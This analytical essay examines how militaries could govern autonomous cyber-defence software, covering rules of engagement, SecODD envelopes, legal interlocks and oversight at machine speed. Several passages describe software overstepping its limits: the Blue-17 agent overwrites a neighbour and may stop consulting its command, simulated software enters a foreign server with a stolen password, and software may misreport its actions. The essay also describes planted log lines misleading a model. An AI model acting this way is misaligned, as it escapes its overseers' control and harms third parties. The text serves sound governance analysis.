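For now, most states require approval from the highest levels of government for many cyber operations, especially offensive ones. In *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) argue that a large war would make this impractical. Large command posts emit signals that an enemy can use to find and target them, so headquarters will have to split up and move around. Communications will fail, and units that wait for approval from the capital may lose the chance to act.

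Legal advice would also move down the chain of command. Bobenrieth and Watts describe a 2017 exercise in which an Army lawyer less than a year out of law school was the only legal adviser to a corps operations centre for three weeks. They expect such situations to become more common, with generalists replacing cyber law specialists. These generalists will have little guidance to consult. Only fifteen of the more than 1,200 pages in the Pentagon's law of war manual cover cyber operations, and three revisions since 2015 have made no substantive changes to that chapter.

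If headquarters can't approve each target during the fighting, it has to decide beforehand which kinds of action a lower commander may take. As early as 2001, Yurcik and Doss's policy paper *Internet Attacks* urged the United States to prepare plans in advance instead of making policy during an attack.

Bobenrieth and Watts forecast mostly from doctrine and current wars, and their argument is stronger for some responses than for others. A local commander knows which computers the fleet needs tonight, so it makes sense to let that commander decide whether to isolate them. That commander is unlikely to know about the talks with the host state, however. Lost communications are also a weaker reason to delegate entry into a foreign server, because a unit that can reach the server over the internet can often reach its headquarters too, though perhaps not over a channel it trusts.

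A lower commander who is given the authority to act might hand the decision to software, even though nobody above them considered that possibility. Whoever delegates the authority should therefore state whether the commander may use it through a machine that chooses its own actions.

### Rules written for a particular system

Boddens Hosang thinks that the classic rules of engagement are adequate for autonomous weapons and cyber operations at present, but that states may eventually have to move from "operator-oriented to weapon-specific" rules. Existing rules seldom explain how to use a weapon, because the operator's training covers that. He also thinks a rule about the general use of computers or software would be meaningless.

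Suppose a rule allows forces to isolate compromised machines on the supply network. An officer can apply it as written. A fixed playbook must specify which alert counts as a compromise, and an adaptive system needs a threshold. A language-model agent might treat as compromised every machine that shares a password with the infected one. The three systems would respond differently to the same rule, which supports Boddens Hosang's argument.

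But rules for particular systems also have problems. Software updates can change what a system does more often than governments approve new rules of engagement. Allies with different software would find it harder to agree on common limits. Political decisions could also end up in technical settings that no minister reads. For example, whether software acts at 80% or 95% confidence partly determines how many innocent people it will affect.

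It seems better to keep the general rules on who may authorise which effects, and attach a sheet for each system. The commander would reapprove the sheet after every significant update. It would resemble a soldier's card, but it has to be complete because the software has no training to fall back on. The limits on the sheet together form an operating envelope, within which the software may act alone. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a formal version, adapted from the "Operational Design Domain" used in regulating self-driving cars.

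### NATO's design for a defensive agent

A NATO research group tried to give software goals as well as limits. Its scientists came from eleven countries and worked from September 2016 to September 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). They designed an agent to run on a military vehicle, ship or drone and fight malware that had already got in, often while the enemy was jamming communications.

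*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) uses rules of engagement to control destructive actions, such as deleting software. The agent may take these actions only on the computer where it resides.

The agent predicts the results of each possible action and builds a tree of future situations. Each goal is a function that scores a situation by how far it fulfils that goal, and the agent picks the plan with the best predicted results. Keeping data intact, protecting the crew and completing the mission are separate goals, and their relative importance can change during the mission.

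In one of the group's examples, a vehicle is in combat when the agent finds an altered system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission. It considers shutting down a radio, but predicts that this could make a weapon malfunction. This is close to what the navy needs, because the agent considers the systems that depend on the infected machine. It works only if the prediction is right and somebody has included the weapon in the agent's goals. In an emergency, when a mistake could do the most harm, the agent is also supposed to deliberate less and choose one of the first plans it finds.

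An appendix to the design shows how hard even the simple limits are to keep. An agent called Blue-17 detects malware, requests help from its command node and two neighbouring agents, and gets no reply. It contains the malware by itself. When one neighbour's reply then arrives with an invalid signature, Blue-17 classifies that neighbour as compromised, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself, all within about half a minute. The design allows agents to copy themselves to friendly devices in exceptional cases, but quarantining software on another machine is hard to reconcile with a rule that confines destructive actions to the agent's own computer. According to the appendix, an agent like Blue-17 might also learn that requests to its command node are pointless, and stop sending them.

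Kott and colleagues left open which formal language could express goals and when someone should overrule those goals. In a related paper, *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), Theron, Kott and colleagues guessed that an effective agent might take about ten years to develop.

An international working group continued the project, and a prototype called AICAproto21 responded to an attack with a defensive action. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, still accepted that such an agent might break the computer it defends. He advised supervisors to adjust its goals and constraints deliberately instead of overriding it during a fight.

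Researchers have since made more progress on limits than on goals. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that 85.7% of defensive systems and all offensive ones can carry out some actions by themselves, but that developers mostly restrict the defensive ones to lower-risk work such as sorting alerts or running predefined repairs. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, designs for coalition networks still refer high-impact actions to a person. *COHORT* found in June 2026 that most defensive agents either worked in abstract simulators or ran reactive playbooks.

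### Two ways to fail in one night

Suppose the fleet has to sail at four in the morning, and the navy's software may isolate any machine on the supply network if the evidence of infection passes a threshold. The software must log what it does and may not act outside the navy's network.

At ten in the evening, the infected machine passes the threshold and the software isolates it. The software has followed every rule, but the isolated machine is the one that releases the fuel orders, so the fuel never arrives and the ships stay in port.

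A duty officer who knew the intent would probably have blocked traffic to the rented server (response 1), which might have stopped the theft, and left the machine connected until the orders had gone out. This wouldn't have broken the rules either, because they permitted isolation but didn't require it.

Suppose the intruder has set the malware to wipe the fuel computers if they lose contact with his server, or if the server sends a command scheduled for midnight. Blocking the traffic would trigger the wipe, and switching the computers off would stop the fuel orders. The software finds the intruder's password in captured traffic, enters the server and cancels the command. The fleet sails on time. The clinic's bookings also survive, but only by luck, because the software never checked who else was using the server.

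Those who design a governance scheme should prefer the first failure, because the navy wrote the rules, bears most of the loss and can correct the mistake the next day. In the second case, the software put the clinic's patients at risk and may have violated the host state's sovereignty. The commander couldn't authorise that through a statement of intent, having no authority to enter the server.

A serious objection is that ships that can't leave port in a war may be destroyed with their crews, and a lost day of bookings looks minor beside that. Armed forces also sometimes forgive officers who break a rule to achieve what their commander wanted. But an officer can explain the decision and answer for it, whether or not the commander is criminally liable. Software that learns to put the intent above the rules may do so on every ship where the navy has installed it, even when it has misinterpreted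 the intent. If entering a server might be necessary to save the fleet, someone with the authority to permit it should decide in advance whether to allow it and under what conditions.

Commander's intent should help software choose among the actions the rules of engagement permit, including doing less than they permit, but should never authorise others. The same limit applies to self-defence. Rules of engagement generally include a clause preserving the right of self-defence, and a program that treated this clause as a general exception could take almost any action under it.

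Checking the software's log against the rules won't reveal the first failure, so the navy also has to monitor the result, for instance by alerting an officer if the fuel depot hasn't confirmed an order by eleven. It would be better to catch the problem earlier. Operations staff could keep a list of the machines the fleet needs in the next day, and the software could require a person's approval before isolating any of them. Exercises would show whether the list is complete.

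The second failure is easier to detect in principle, because somebody can compare each action with the rules. A separate system at the network's boundary should record those actions, since software that breaks a rule may also misreport what it did. That system could also block unapproved connections, which would have kept the software out of the server.

A breach may go unnoticed when the operation succeeds. The navy will certainly investigate if a fleet doesn't sail, but it has little reason to do so when one leaves on time. Reviewers therefore need to examine every breach, whatever the outcome, or the navy may never learn that its software entered a server the clinic was using.

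## Writing permitted responses into the machine

Written limits for defensive software have to specify details that an officer would work out on the spot, such as how to tell that maintenance is under way and what to do if that is unclear. In October 2026, Kang and colleagues proposed a format for such limits in their framework, SecODD, which is based on rules that confine a self-driving car to stated roads and conditions. They wrote it for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, but a navy could use most of it.

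### The envelope as a set of combinations

SecODD describes an action by the asset it affects (A), the time (T), the sensitivity of the data involved (D) and the type of response (P). The envelope is a set of approved combinations of these:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

The right-hand side contains every possible combination, and the envelope is the part the organisation approves. A navy that lists three kinds of machine, two periods, two levels of data and four responses has 48 combinations and might approve ten. It could let software isolate an office laptop at any hour but a fuel-ordering computer only when no ship is about to sail, a rule that four separate lists couldn't express.

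Kang and colleagues give a simpler example for a company, which does amount to four lists.

| | Software may act | Software may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live operations; test accounts | Accounts that control live systems; services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
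| Data | Public, internal or of low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across a whole organisation; change policies for several organisations at once |

Two people together can still approve an action on live accounts or customer services. The software may only give advice if its information about planned changes is missing or out of date.

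### From advice to halt

The envelope determines which actions the software may take, and a control state determines how much it may do without approval. SecODD has four control states. Three correspond to tiers, which set out what the organisation must have in place before it uses the software in that state.

| Control state | What the software may do | Tier and obligations |
|---|---|---|
| s0, advice | Propose an action for a person to approve | T1: ordinary AI governance |
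| s1, reversible action | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time, such as quarantining one machine for minutes | T2: risk assessment, override, logging, rollback and safety updates |
| s2, high-impact action | Take approved actions with serious legal or business consequences, which people must review afterwards | T3: all seven safe-harbour conditions, formal authorisation, independent validation, financial cover and reporting to a registry |
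| s3, halt | Almost nothing, because the operator has suspended it | None |

Alarms, overrides and failed updates can move the software from one state to another. A qualified operator must be able to halt it through at least two independent channels. The halt must reduce the software's powers, so an emergency account must not give the software or an intruder more access.

In law, a safe harbour protects people who meet certain conditions. SecODD's version gives no legal immunity, but it sets out what an organisation should be able to prove if it says that it took due care:

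1. It has declared a numbered version of the envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People approve high-impact actions in advance, and can review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers have attacked the system and have also run it in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions without carrying them out.
4. Logs that nobody can secretly alter record what the software received, which version ran, what it did and who overrode it.
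5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule, using more than one channel.
7. The organisation reports incidents to the responsible registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way connection to the log archive in high-impact deployments, so that the software can send records but can't change them afterwards. They also want every command tied to the exact model, prompt, policy and playbook that produced it. Otherwise investigators may test a version that the vendor has updated since the software issued the command.

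### Two measures and an invented example

P_int is the probability that a qualified person can override the software within a set time, given its control state and the moment. An organisation can estimate it from logs of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, tests of the override channels and records of who was on call. It then enters into a second measure, L, which indicates how much the organisation that deployed the software has to answer for after an action:

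L = a·[outside envelope] + b·(1 − P_int) + c·[safe-harbour breach]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The weights a, b and c are policy choices.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that staff overrode the software in time in 170 of 200 drills. P_int is then 170/200, or 0.85. For an action inside the envelope, with no safe-harbour breach, L is 0.3 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.045. If the same action falls outside the envelope, L is 0.4 + 0.045 = 0.445, about ten times as high.

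Staff may succeed less often at night than on average. If 40 of those drills took place at night and staff succeeded in only 22 of them, P_int at night is 0.55, and L for a permitted action triples to 0.135. The formula can account for this because P_int depends on the time, but an organisation will notice the difference only if it runs drills at night.

L does not measure harm, so it is the same whether the software locks out three people or three million. It does not calculate damages or settle legal liability, and it covers only the organisation that deployed the software. For vendors and service providers, SecODD records each party's role, authority, duties and evidence, so that investigators can work out who could have prevented the failure.

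The first term also counts every action outside the envelope equally, so an action taken one minute after an approved period ends adds as much to L as one that nobody would ever have approved. An organisation can also improve its score by declaring a wider envelope. Independent testing should discourage this if testers are allowed to reject an envelope as too wide, as well as check how the software behaves inside it.

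### A false alarm and a mass lockout

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two imagined failures. In the first, an approved migration renames files in bulk on a critical server. Software at tier T2 detects the renaming, which is typical of ransomware, and isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account the application runs under. The isolation takes down a service that customers use.

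The logs, override time and rollback all pass the audit, but the envelope fails because nobody had entered the migration in it. L therefore counts mainly against the organisation that deployed the software, although the review also criticises the supplier and the infrastructure provider. The proposed remedies are to limit the software to giving advice when information about planned changes is missing, to require two independent signs of ransomware, and to suspend the software's authority if it keeps raising false alarms on the same kind of critical asset.

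This scenario also shows how hard it is to assign an action to a state. Kang and colleagues treat the whole response as reversible (s1), yet they use freezing such an account on a critical system as their example when defining high-impact action (s2). Under that definition, the stricter T3 obligations would have applied. An organisation could deliberately treat such a response as reversible to avoid those obligations.

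In the second failure, somebody has wrongly given T3 software the power to revoke every credential in an organisation. Maintenance makes the clocks drift, so the one-time codes that staff use to log in stop working. The software misclassifies the burst of failed logins as an attack with stolen passwords and locks everybody out. It sends the case for human review only afterwards.

The envelope and the human-review check both fail here. Kang and colleagues would bar the software from organisation-wide revocation and require two people to approve any high-impact action on accounts. During maintenance or a clock fault, they would restrict the software to giving advice or halt it. Staff could still use milder measures, such as limiting login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity.

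Kang and colleagues' scoring of the lockout is incomplete. They say that the lockout raises the first two terms of L, but timely human review is also a safe-harbour condition, so the third term should probably count as well. Counting it would penalise the same failure twice.

Both scenarios are thought experiments that Kang and colleagues wrote themselves and assessed against their own criteria, without running the framework on a network. They accept that the weights and pass marks, such as having 95% of the required evidence, need calibration against data from real security centres. SecODD is useful as a checklist now, but nobody knows yet whether a low L is associated with fewer accidents.

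### An envelope for the navy

An invented envelope for the navy's five responses might look like this.

| Response | Trigger | Limit | Expiry | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the traffic | Two independent signs that an address receives stolen data | That address only, at the navy's own boundary; never the fuel depot or headquarters | 24 hours, unless an officer renews the block | Delete the rule and check that normal traffic flows |
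| 2. Isolate the infected machine | Two independent signs of infection, on a machine the fleet doesn't need in the next day | Three machines a night; each keeps its link to the monitoring centre | Permission ends with the watch; an officer reviews each isolation within an hour | Reconnect the machine and resend any waiting orders |
| 3. Redirect the traffic | The responsible authority has approved it for this server | Providers in the navy's own country; this address only | 12 hours, or sooner if the address changes hands | Providers restore the route, and the navy checks it |
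| 4. Enter the server and delete the malware | The host state has consented, and the hosting company has said who else uses the server | The malware's files only, in one session | One hour, or sooner if the company adds a customer | Restore copied files; nothing undoes the entry |
| 5. Disable the server | As for response 4, and deletion has failed | A shutdown without wiping, outside the clinic's opening hours | One attempt within ten minutes of approval; restart after an hour | Restart the server and check the bookings |

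Software could carry out responses 1 and 2 in the reversible state without a person's approval. For the other three, it would stay in the advice state, where it can prepare requests but a person must approve each one. Even a precisely written envelope can't grant authority that the rules of engagement withhold.

The software's permission to isolate further machines expires, but a machine it has already isolated stays isolated until an officer decides to reconnect it. If the software reconnected an infected machine automatically after an hour, the intruder could regain access just by waiting. A block on an outside address can safely expire automatically if the software checks for the theft again and is still allowed to renew the block once.

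Whoever fills in the rollback column should check what each rollback restores. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that, when it acts alone, may only take reversible measures and must attach a script for undoing each one. The system first tries each measure on a digital copy of the network to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only server that translates names into addresses. But it counts cutting a live session as reversible because the user can log in again, even though a half-finished fuel order may be lost.

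### Checking each action before it happens

An envelope of permitted responses needs a mechanism to enforce it. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) puts ordinary code between a language model and the network's defences. The model investigates an alert and returns a report in a fixed format. The code carries out the requested action only after checking that the report is complete and the action is on an approved list.

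In 18 trials of a ransomware-style attack on a small company network, the code accepted a request to block traffic 13 times, and each block contained the attack. In four other trials, the code rejected the model's report because it didn't follow the format, so those investigations led to no action. In the remaining trial, the model decided not to act.

An intruder could still plant a misleading line in the logs and cause the model to block an innocent address. The damage would be limited to actions on the list, but if the list includes blocking, the model could block the fuel depot. Barbieri and colleagues designed a further check that the target appears in the evidence the model examined, but applied it only after the trials. It would catch an address the model had made up, but not the depot's address if the intruder had sent hostile traffic that seemed to come from there.

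A second language model could do the checking instead, and would understand more than a list does. The trouble is that two models may make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula for software flaws that slip past a checker:

P(escape) = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that one system makes an error in a given situation, t is the chance that the other misses it, and E is the average over all situations. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the two tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of cases go wrong unnoticed. If they always fail together, as many as 10% could. Ghanem argues that fixed rules and formal proofs restore independence for the kinds of error they cover. A list of permitted actions reliably catches a forbidden action, but not a permitted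 action against the wrong machine.

### Intents that expire

*Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* uses formal "intents", each describing a condition that should hold, such as that an infected machine can't reach the attacker's server. An envelope instead lists what software may do. One agent derives intents from alerts, and another finds the tools to enforce them. There are often several options. For one attack on a login system, the paper lists four countermeasures that could each be enough. They include rebooting the machine and filtering certain requests to the operating system, and experts would probably prefer the filtering.

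An intent can be persistent, meaning that the software keeps enforcing it if the attacker finds another route. Each persistent intent has a "time to live", a counter that drops by one every round, and the software deletes the intent when the counter reaches zero. This counter is a neat way to implement the expiry column of the navy's table. SecODD mostly specifies when software may act and how quickly it must be able to undo an action, and gives less detail on how long an effect may last.

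However, the agent that plans the defence can replace one intent with another, which resets the counter. A block could then continue indefinitely without any officer renewing it. The enforcing agent also corrects departures from an intent without asking anyone, so it might restore a firewall rule that an officer has deleted by hand. The navy would need a separate limit on renewals and a way to withdraw the intent itself.

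The researchers demonstrated two intents on one infected component of a small container system, one to filter its traffic and one to remove a malicious file. They did not evaluate how well the approach performs.

### The legal interlock

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) focus more on whose authority an action rests on. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November, registers each AI system to an identified legal person and attaches machine-readable legal documents to it. Software outside the AI model, called a "legal interlock", checks each act against these documents before it happens. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to the system that keeps the AI's legal record.

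In a military version, these documents would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan, and the record would name the officer who approved the plan. For some actions, a clause could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer. The AI carries a signed copy of its permissions, so the interlock keeps working if the connection to headquarters fails. In a fictional exercise, a rescue drone loses contact in the mountains. An onboard chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the plan, and the drone's authority ends at the plan's limits.

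SecODD and AULA would complement each other fairly well. SecODD is more specific about drills, rollback and the time allowed for an override, while AULA covers more fully who approved an action, how authority passes between agents, and what authority remains when nobody can be reached. Neither scheme regulates what its drafters leave out. If the documents permit isolating infected machines and don't mention fuel orders, the interlock will allow the isolation that keeps the fleet in port.

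Blycha and colleagues accept that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents. They leave judgments about civilian harm to the commander and the legal officer, although software could inform those judgments. Simulations of AULA are running on a supercomputer, but the results have not been published. There is also no formal specification yet to support the claim that the design prevents certain failures altogether. Its developers have a commercial interest, since they invite governments to discuss building it.

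### Two commands on a supply network

A list of prepared commands can limit an agent to known actions, but the agent can still choose badly among them. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a cyber range, an artificial network built for exercises, run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network had 37 virtual machines and resembled one the navy would use to track maintenance, buy spare parts and store costs and salaries.

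An automated attacker called Lore had two hours in each of 134 episodes. One version headed for the payroll server by the fastest route, and the other explored more widely. The defending agents had two commands, one to power off a machine and one to block its traffic to other parts of the network. Every 30 seconds the system checked for new alerts, and an agent could respond to them or wait.

Nyberg and colleagues compared a fixed rule, which responded to every alert it recognised, with two agents that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. One agent had trained with some false and missing alerts. They also ran episodes in which nobody defended the network. Five people with experience of reading logs tried the task too, using the same two commands.

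The score was a penalty based on each machine's ratings, from 1 to 5, for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, a machine under the attacker's control added its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the penalty. Powering off a machine added its availability rating, and blocking it added half as much. The table gives the average combined penalty for the attack and the defence in episodes where simulated staff were also working on the network, with slight rounding differences.

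| Defender | Attacker heading for payroll | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 + 0 = 2,883 | 10,875 + 0 = 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 + 8,046 = 9,525 | 2,050 + 10,107 = 12,157 |
| Agent trained on clean alerts | 1,435 + 11,770 = 13,205 | 1,815 + 12,456 = 14,270 |
| Agent trained on noisy alerts | 1,655 + 4,157 = 5,812 | 3,032 + 5,565 = 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 + 815 = 2,956 | 1,806 + 1,069 = 2,875 |

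All three automated defenders reduced the damage from the attack, but mostly by switching off or blocking so much that the total cost rose. Against the attacker heading for payroll, doing nothing had the lowest total cost. Against the exploring attacker, only the agent trained on noisy alerts did better than doing nothing. The five people tested did far better than any of the software, mainly because they ignored false alarms. Five is too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the gap is large. It is unclear whether people would do as well against a faster attacker.

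False alarms accounted for much of the automated defenders' total costs. When the simulated staff were sending emails and opening files, total costs against the payroll attacker rose by 80% to 109%. The defence costs come from the ratings, so they don't show how many orders for spare parts would have been lost. They also depend on how the organisation rates availability, so a navy that cared more about secrecy than about keeping its machines running would rank the defenders differently.

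The researchers also ran into informative practical problems. In an early version, blocking a machine also cut off its alerts to the monitoring centre, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. That is why the navy's envelope keeps this link open. Commands sometimes failed because a queue was full, but the system treated them as successful. The researchers had to drop a command for removing user accounts, because the attacker usually took over the main administrator account and removing it broke the machine. The simulated staff also switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability.

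Nyberg and colleagues consider their agents far from practical use, mainly because they react so strongly to false alerts. The agents also had no command for reconnecting a machine or switching it back on, and no envelope protecting the most important machines. A rollback command and a cap on the number of machines the agents could disconnect or switch off would probably have made the defence less disruptive. How much less is unknown, so the test is worth repeating with both.

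### An attacker who adapts

The main objection to fixing an envelope of permitted responses in advance is that nobody can foresee what an adaptive attacker will do. An intruder who learns that the software only gives advice during maintenance can strike then. If the software never isolates the machines the fleet needs, he can hide on one of those. He could also fake signs of infection on a healthy machine so that the navy's own software takes it offline.

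The cyber range test weakens this objection a little. The people had the same two commands as the agents, and against the exploring attacker their total cost was a third of the best agent's. Two commands were enough for them, and the agents' main weakness was choosing when and where to use them. An envelope limits the few available responses, so the people writing it don't have to predict every attack. But Lore worked from configured priorities, whereas a capable human intruder would study the defence and look for its gaps.

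SecODD addresses this with the conditional extension, a rule written Φ(ω, c) that permits an action ω when the observable context c meets stated conditions, such as the severity of the incident. In the paper's example, a strong sign of ransomware and a fresh attestation (recent technical proof of a system's integrity) may together temporarily allow the software to isolate a live system that the envelope normally protects.

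That example is risky. In the false-alarm scenario, the migration also looked like ransomware on a critical server, and an attestation could well have been fresh, because nobody had tampered with anything. The extension might then have allowed the mistake that the envelope should prevent. An intruder could also exploit it by renaming a few thousand files so that the software shuts down the server. People also have to write the extension in advance, so it covers only emergencies they have imagined.

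Extensions are safer if their conditions depend on something an intruder inside the network can't produce. The navy could let software isolate a fuel-ordering computer for ten minutes if headquarters has declared a high alert over a separate channel and a backup computer has taken over the orders. AULA has a sensible rule for a separate component that oversees an AI agent and learns from a responsible person's past decisions. The component may narrow the agent's authority or require more approvals, but only the responsible person can widen that authority. An intruder who manipulates the component therefore can't use it to give the agent permission to enter a foreign server, though he can still make it too restrictive, which is a real drawback during an attack.

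An attacker can still turn a permitted response into a trigger, as with the malware that wipes the fuel computers if the navy blocks its traffic. A condition could have prevented this only if somebody had thought of it. But the navy can slow the response. If the software first blocks the traffic of one computer that the fleet can spare, and waits a few minutes before blocking the rest, the navy loses one computer and learns what the malware does.

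## What human oversight can do at machine speed

Waiting a few minutes between blocking one computer and blocking the rest also gives an officer a chance to step in. Oversight fails if the officer is asleep, doesn't understand the alert or has no working way to stop the software, even if the rules name a responsible person.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

People can approve each action beforehand, supervise the software and override its mistakes, or set its limits in advance and review its record afterwards. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) explains the usual terms for these arrangements in debates about autonomous weapons. Someone "in the loop" must authorise each use of force. Someone "on the loop" supervises a system that can fire by itself, and may have only a short time to veto it. "Off the loop" means the system acts without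 human involvement at that moment. That label is a little misleading for cyber defence, because people still decide what the software may do and can withdraw it if they find problems in the logs.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that anyone who decides to use lethal force needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from these conditions. Defensive cyber operations are rarely lethal, but an officer who supervises them needs much the same things, plus a way to stop them.

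| What the person needs | Approval of each action | Supervision with override | Design and later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to examine the case before anything happens | Enough to notice a mistake before the harm is permanent | Days or weeks beforehand, and again afterwards |
| Information | The evidence, the target and who else uses it | What the software is doing now, and why | Test results, a list of vital machines, complete logs |
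| Competence | Judging evidence and weighing harm | Telling a mistake from an unusual but correct action | Foreseeing how the limits will work in a crisis |
| Means to stop the action | Refusing permission | An override that still works during an attack | Expiry times, automatic halts, withdrawing the software |

Human approval can be a weak safeguard. Suppose the duty officer's screen shows only "infected machine, 94% confidence" and a button. The officer has the authority to refuse but no information that would justify refusing. Bode warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental rather than meaningful" when nobody has considered what that person needs. In this case, the officer mainly needs to know that the machine still has to send fuel orders tonight.

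Whether an officer can effectively supervise an action depends on how long it takes and whether anyone can undo it. Isolating a machine takes effect at once, but an officer who notices the mistake after ten minutes can reconnect it and lose only ten minutes of orders. Deleting files on a foreign server can take only a second, so an officer watching it may have no time to stop it and no way to restore the files, even if the procedure calls this supervision.

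For actions too fast to supervise, Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would first work with the system in simulations that slow down cyber countermeasures, so they can review each decision and the probabilities behind it. They would then authorise a set of future actions and take responsibility for them.

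The medical comparison also reveals a weakness, since people often misjudge what they will want later, as Danks and Danks point out. Unlike an incapacitated patient, a commander can still revise the directive. It would make sense to confirm it at every change of watch and whenever the sailing time changes.

Control by design can also omit the factor that matters most. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* describes military systems that act without human input once every component reports "go". This saves time and reduces operators' work, but the preset parameters may not cover the situation that arises, such as an urgent fuel order for which nobody created an indicator.

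Later review requires staff, and the Pentagon is short of them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project, by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps to teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and they included target recognition and surveillance analysis, so it is weak evidence about cyber defence in particular. But a commander who gives up approval in return for later review should at least find out who will do it.

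### Whether speed justifies delegation

Even when attacks move faster than people can approve responses and delay causes harm, it follows that software must act alone only if its action would prevent the harm and its mistakes would do less harm than the delay. Supporters of letting software act alone usually argue from speed and the harm of delay, and seldom state these two further premises. They also treat all responses alike, although the navy's five differ a great deal.

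| Response | Does the attack outpace approval? | Does waiting cause harm? | Should software act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the traffic | Yes, files can leave within seconds | Yes, nobody can recall a stolen file | Yes, except against addresses the fleet relies on |
| 2. Isolate the infected machine | Yes, if the malware is spreading | Yes, if it is spreading; otherwise little, once a block works | Yes, for machines the fleet can spare |
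| 3. Redirect the traffic | Sometimes, as in a flood of traffic | A lot in a flood; little after a successful block | No, but providers can prepare in advance |
| 4. Enter the server and delete the malware | Rarely, once a block works | Little for the navy | No |
| 5. Disable the server | Rarely, once a block works | Little for the navy | No |

All the premises hold for blocking, since the files leave quickly, the block stops them, and a mistaken block is easy to undo. But a successful block also removes most of the urgency of entering or disabling the server. The navy can spend the next day asking the hosting company who else uses the server, and it loses no more files in the meantime. The intruder might turn to other victims, which is a good reason to phone the company quickly but a poor reason to enter the server without asking anyone.

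A flood of traffic is harder to deal with because it can fill the navy's connection before the navy's own equipment can discard any of it. Only the providers can help then, and they must act quickly. The navy can agree on a procedure with them beforehand so that the officer can start it with one phone call.

The most difficult case is a command on the intruder's server that will wipe the fuel computers at midnight. If the software detects it at 10 p.m., officers have two hours to prepare backups and find somebody with the authority to act. If the software detects it at one minute to midnight, nobody can approve anything in time. Even then, the lack of time doesn't justify entry by itself. Entry would also require confirmation that deleting the command cancels the wipe instead of triggering it and that nobody else depends on the server, but the navy's software has confirmed neither.

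Faster attackers strengthen the case for automation. An officer who approves blocks one at a time cannot keep up with an intruder whose software rents a new server every few seconds. But the navy's software can block new addresses just as quickly without acting outside the navy's network. If anything, the intruder's speed weakens the case for entering those servers, because nobody has studied the new ones.

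### The governance latency gap

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a wider problem, the "governance latency gap", which arises when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than people can judge, authorise or account for its actions. For example, a power grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. The researchers argue that current rules on AI and cybersecurity rest on four assumptions that fail under these conditions.

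- **A human makes an accountable decision.** After a power cut, a regulator may ask who isolated the substation. Nobody did so at that moment, and responsibility is spread among designers, operators, vendors and owners.
- **Escalation is a human procedure.** Operators normally notify others before they take a drastic step. Software may block another operator's traffic before anyone has sent a notice.
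- **People can understand the decision while it happens.** Nobody can follow reasoning that takes milliseconds, so investigators have to reconstruct it from logs, sensor data and the state of the model.
- **Responsibility stays within borders.** Isolating a substation in one country can disrupt the grid next door.

Their smart-grid case combines the four. A defensive system monitors a substation's network and detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, devices that disconnect faulty equipment. Within milliseconds it isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks outside sources and sets up decoys. Each step makes sense to an engineer, but the effects may reach a neighbouring grid before operators in either control room know about them.

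Yazdinejad and colleagues make a convincing case on notice and cross-border effects. Their case is less convincing on accountability, because whoever approved the system and its limits can still answer for that decision months later, even though nobody approves each individual action. They in effect accept this, since their remedy moves authority to the people who set the limits.

Yazdinejad and colleagues write that sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent. Schmitt and Haataja would disagree, since both hold a state responsible for software it deploys even if nobody intended the result. Yazdinejad and colleagues are more convincing about private operators, because companies run many power grids, while the UN's norms on cyberspace mostly concern what states do.

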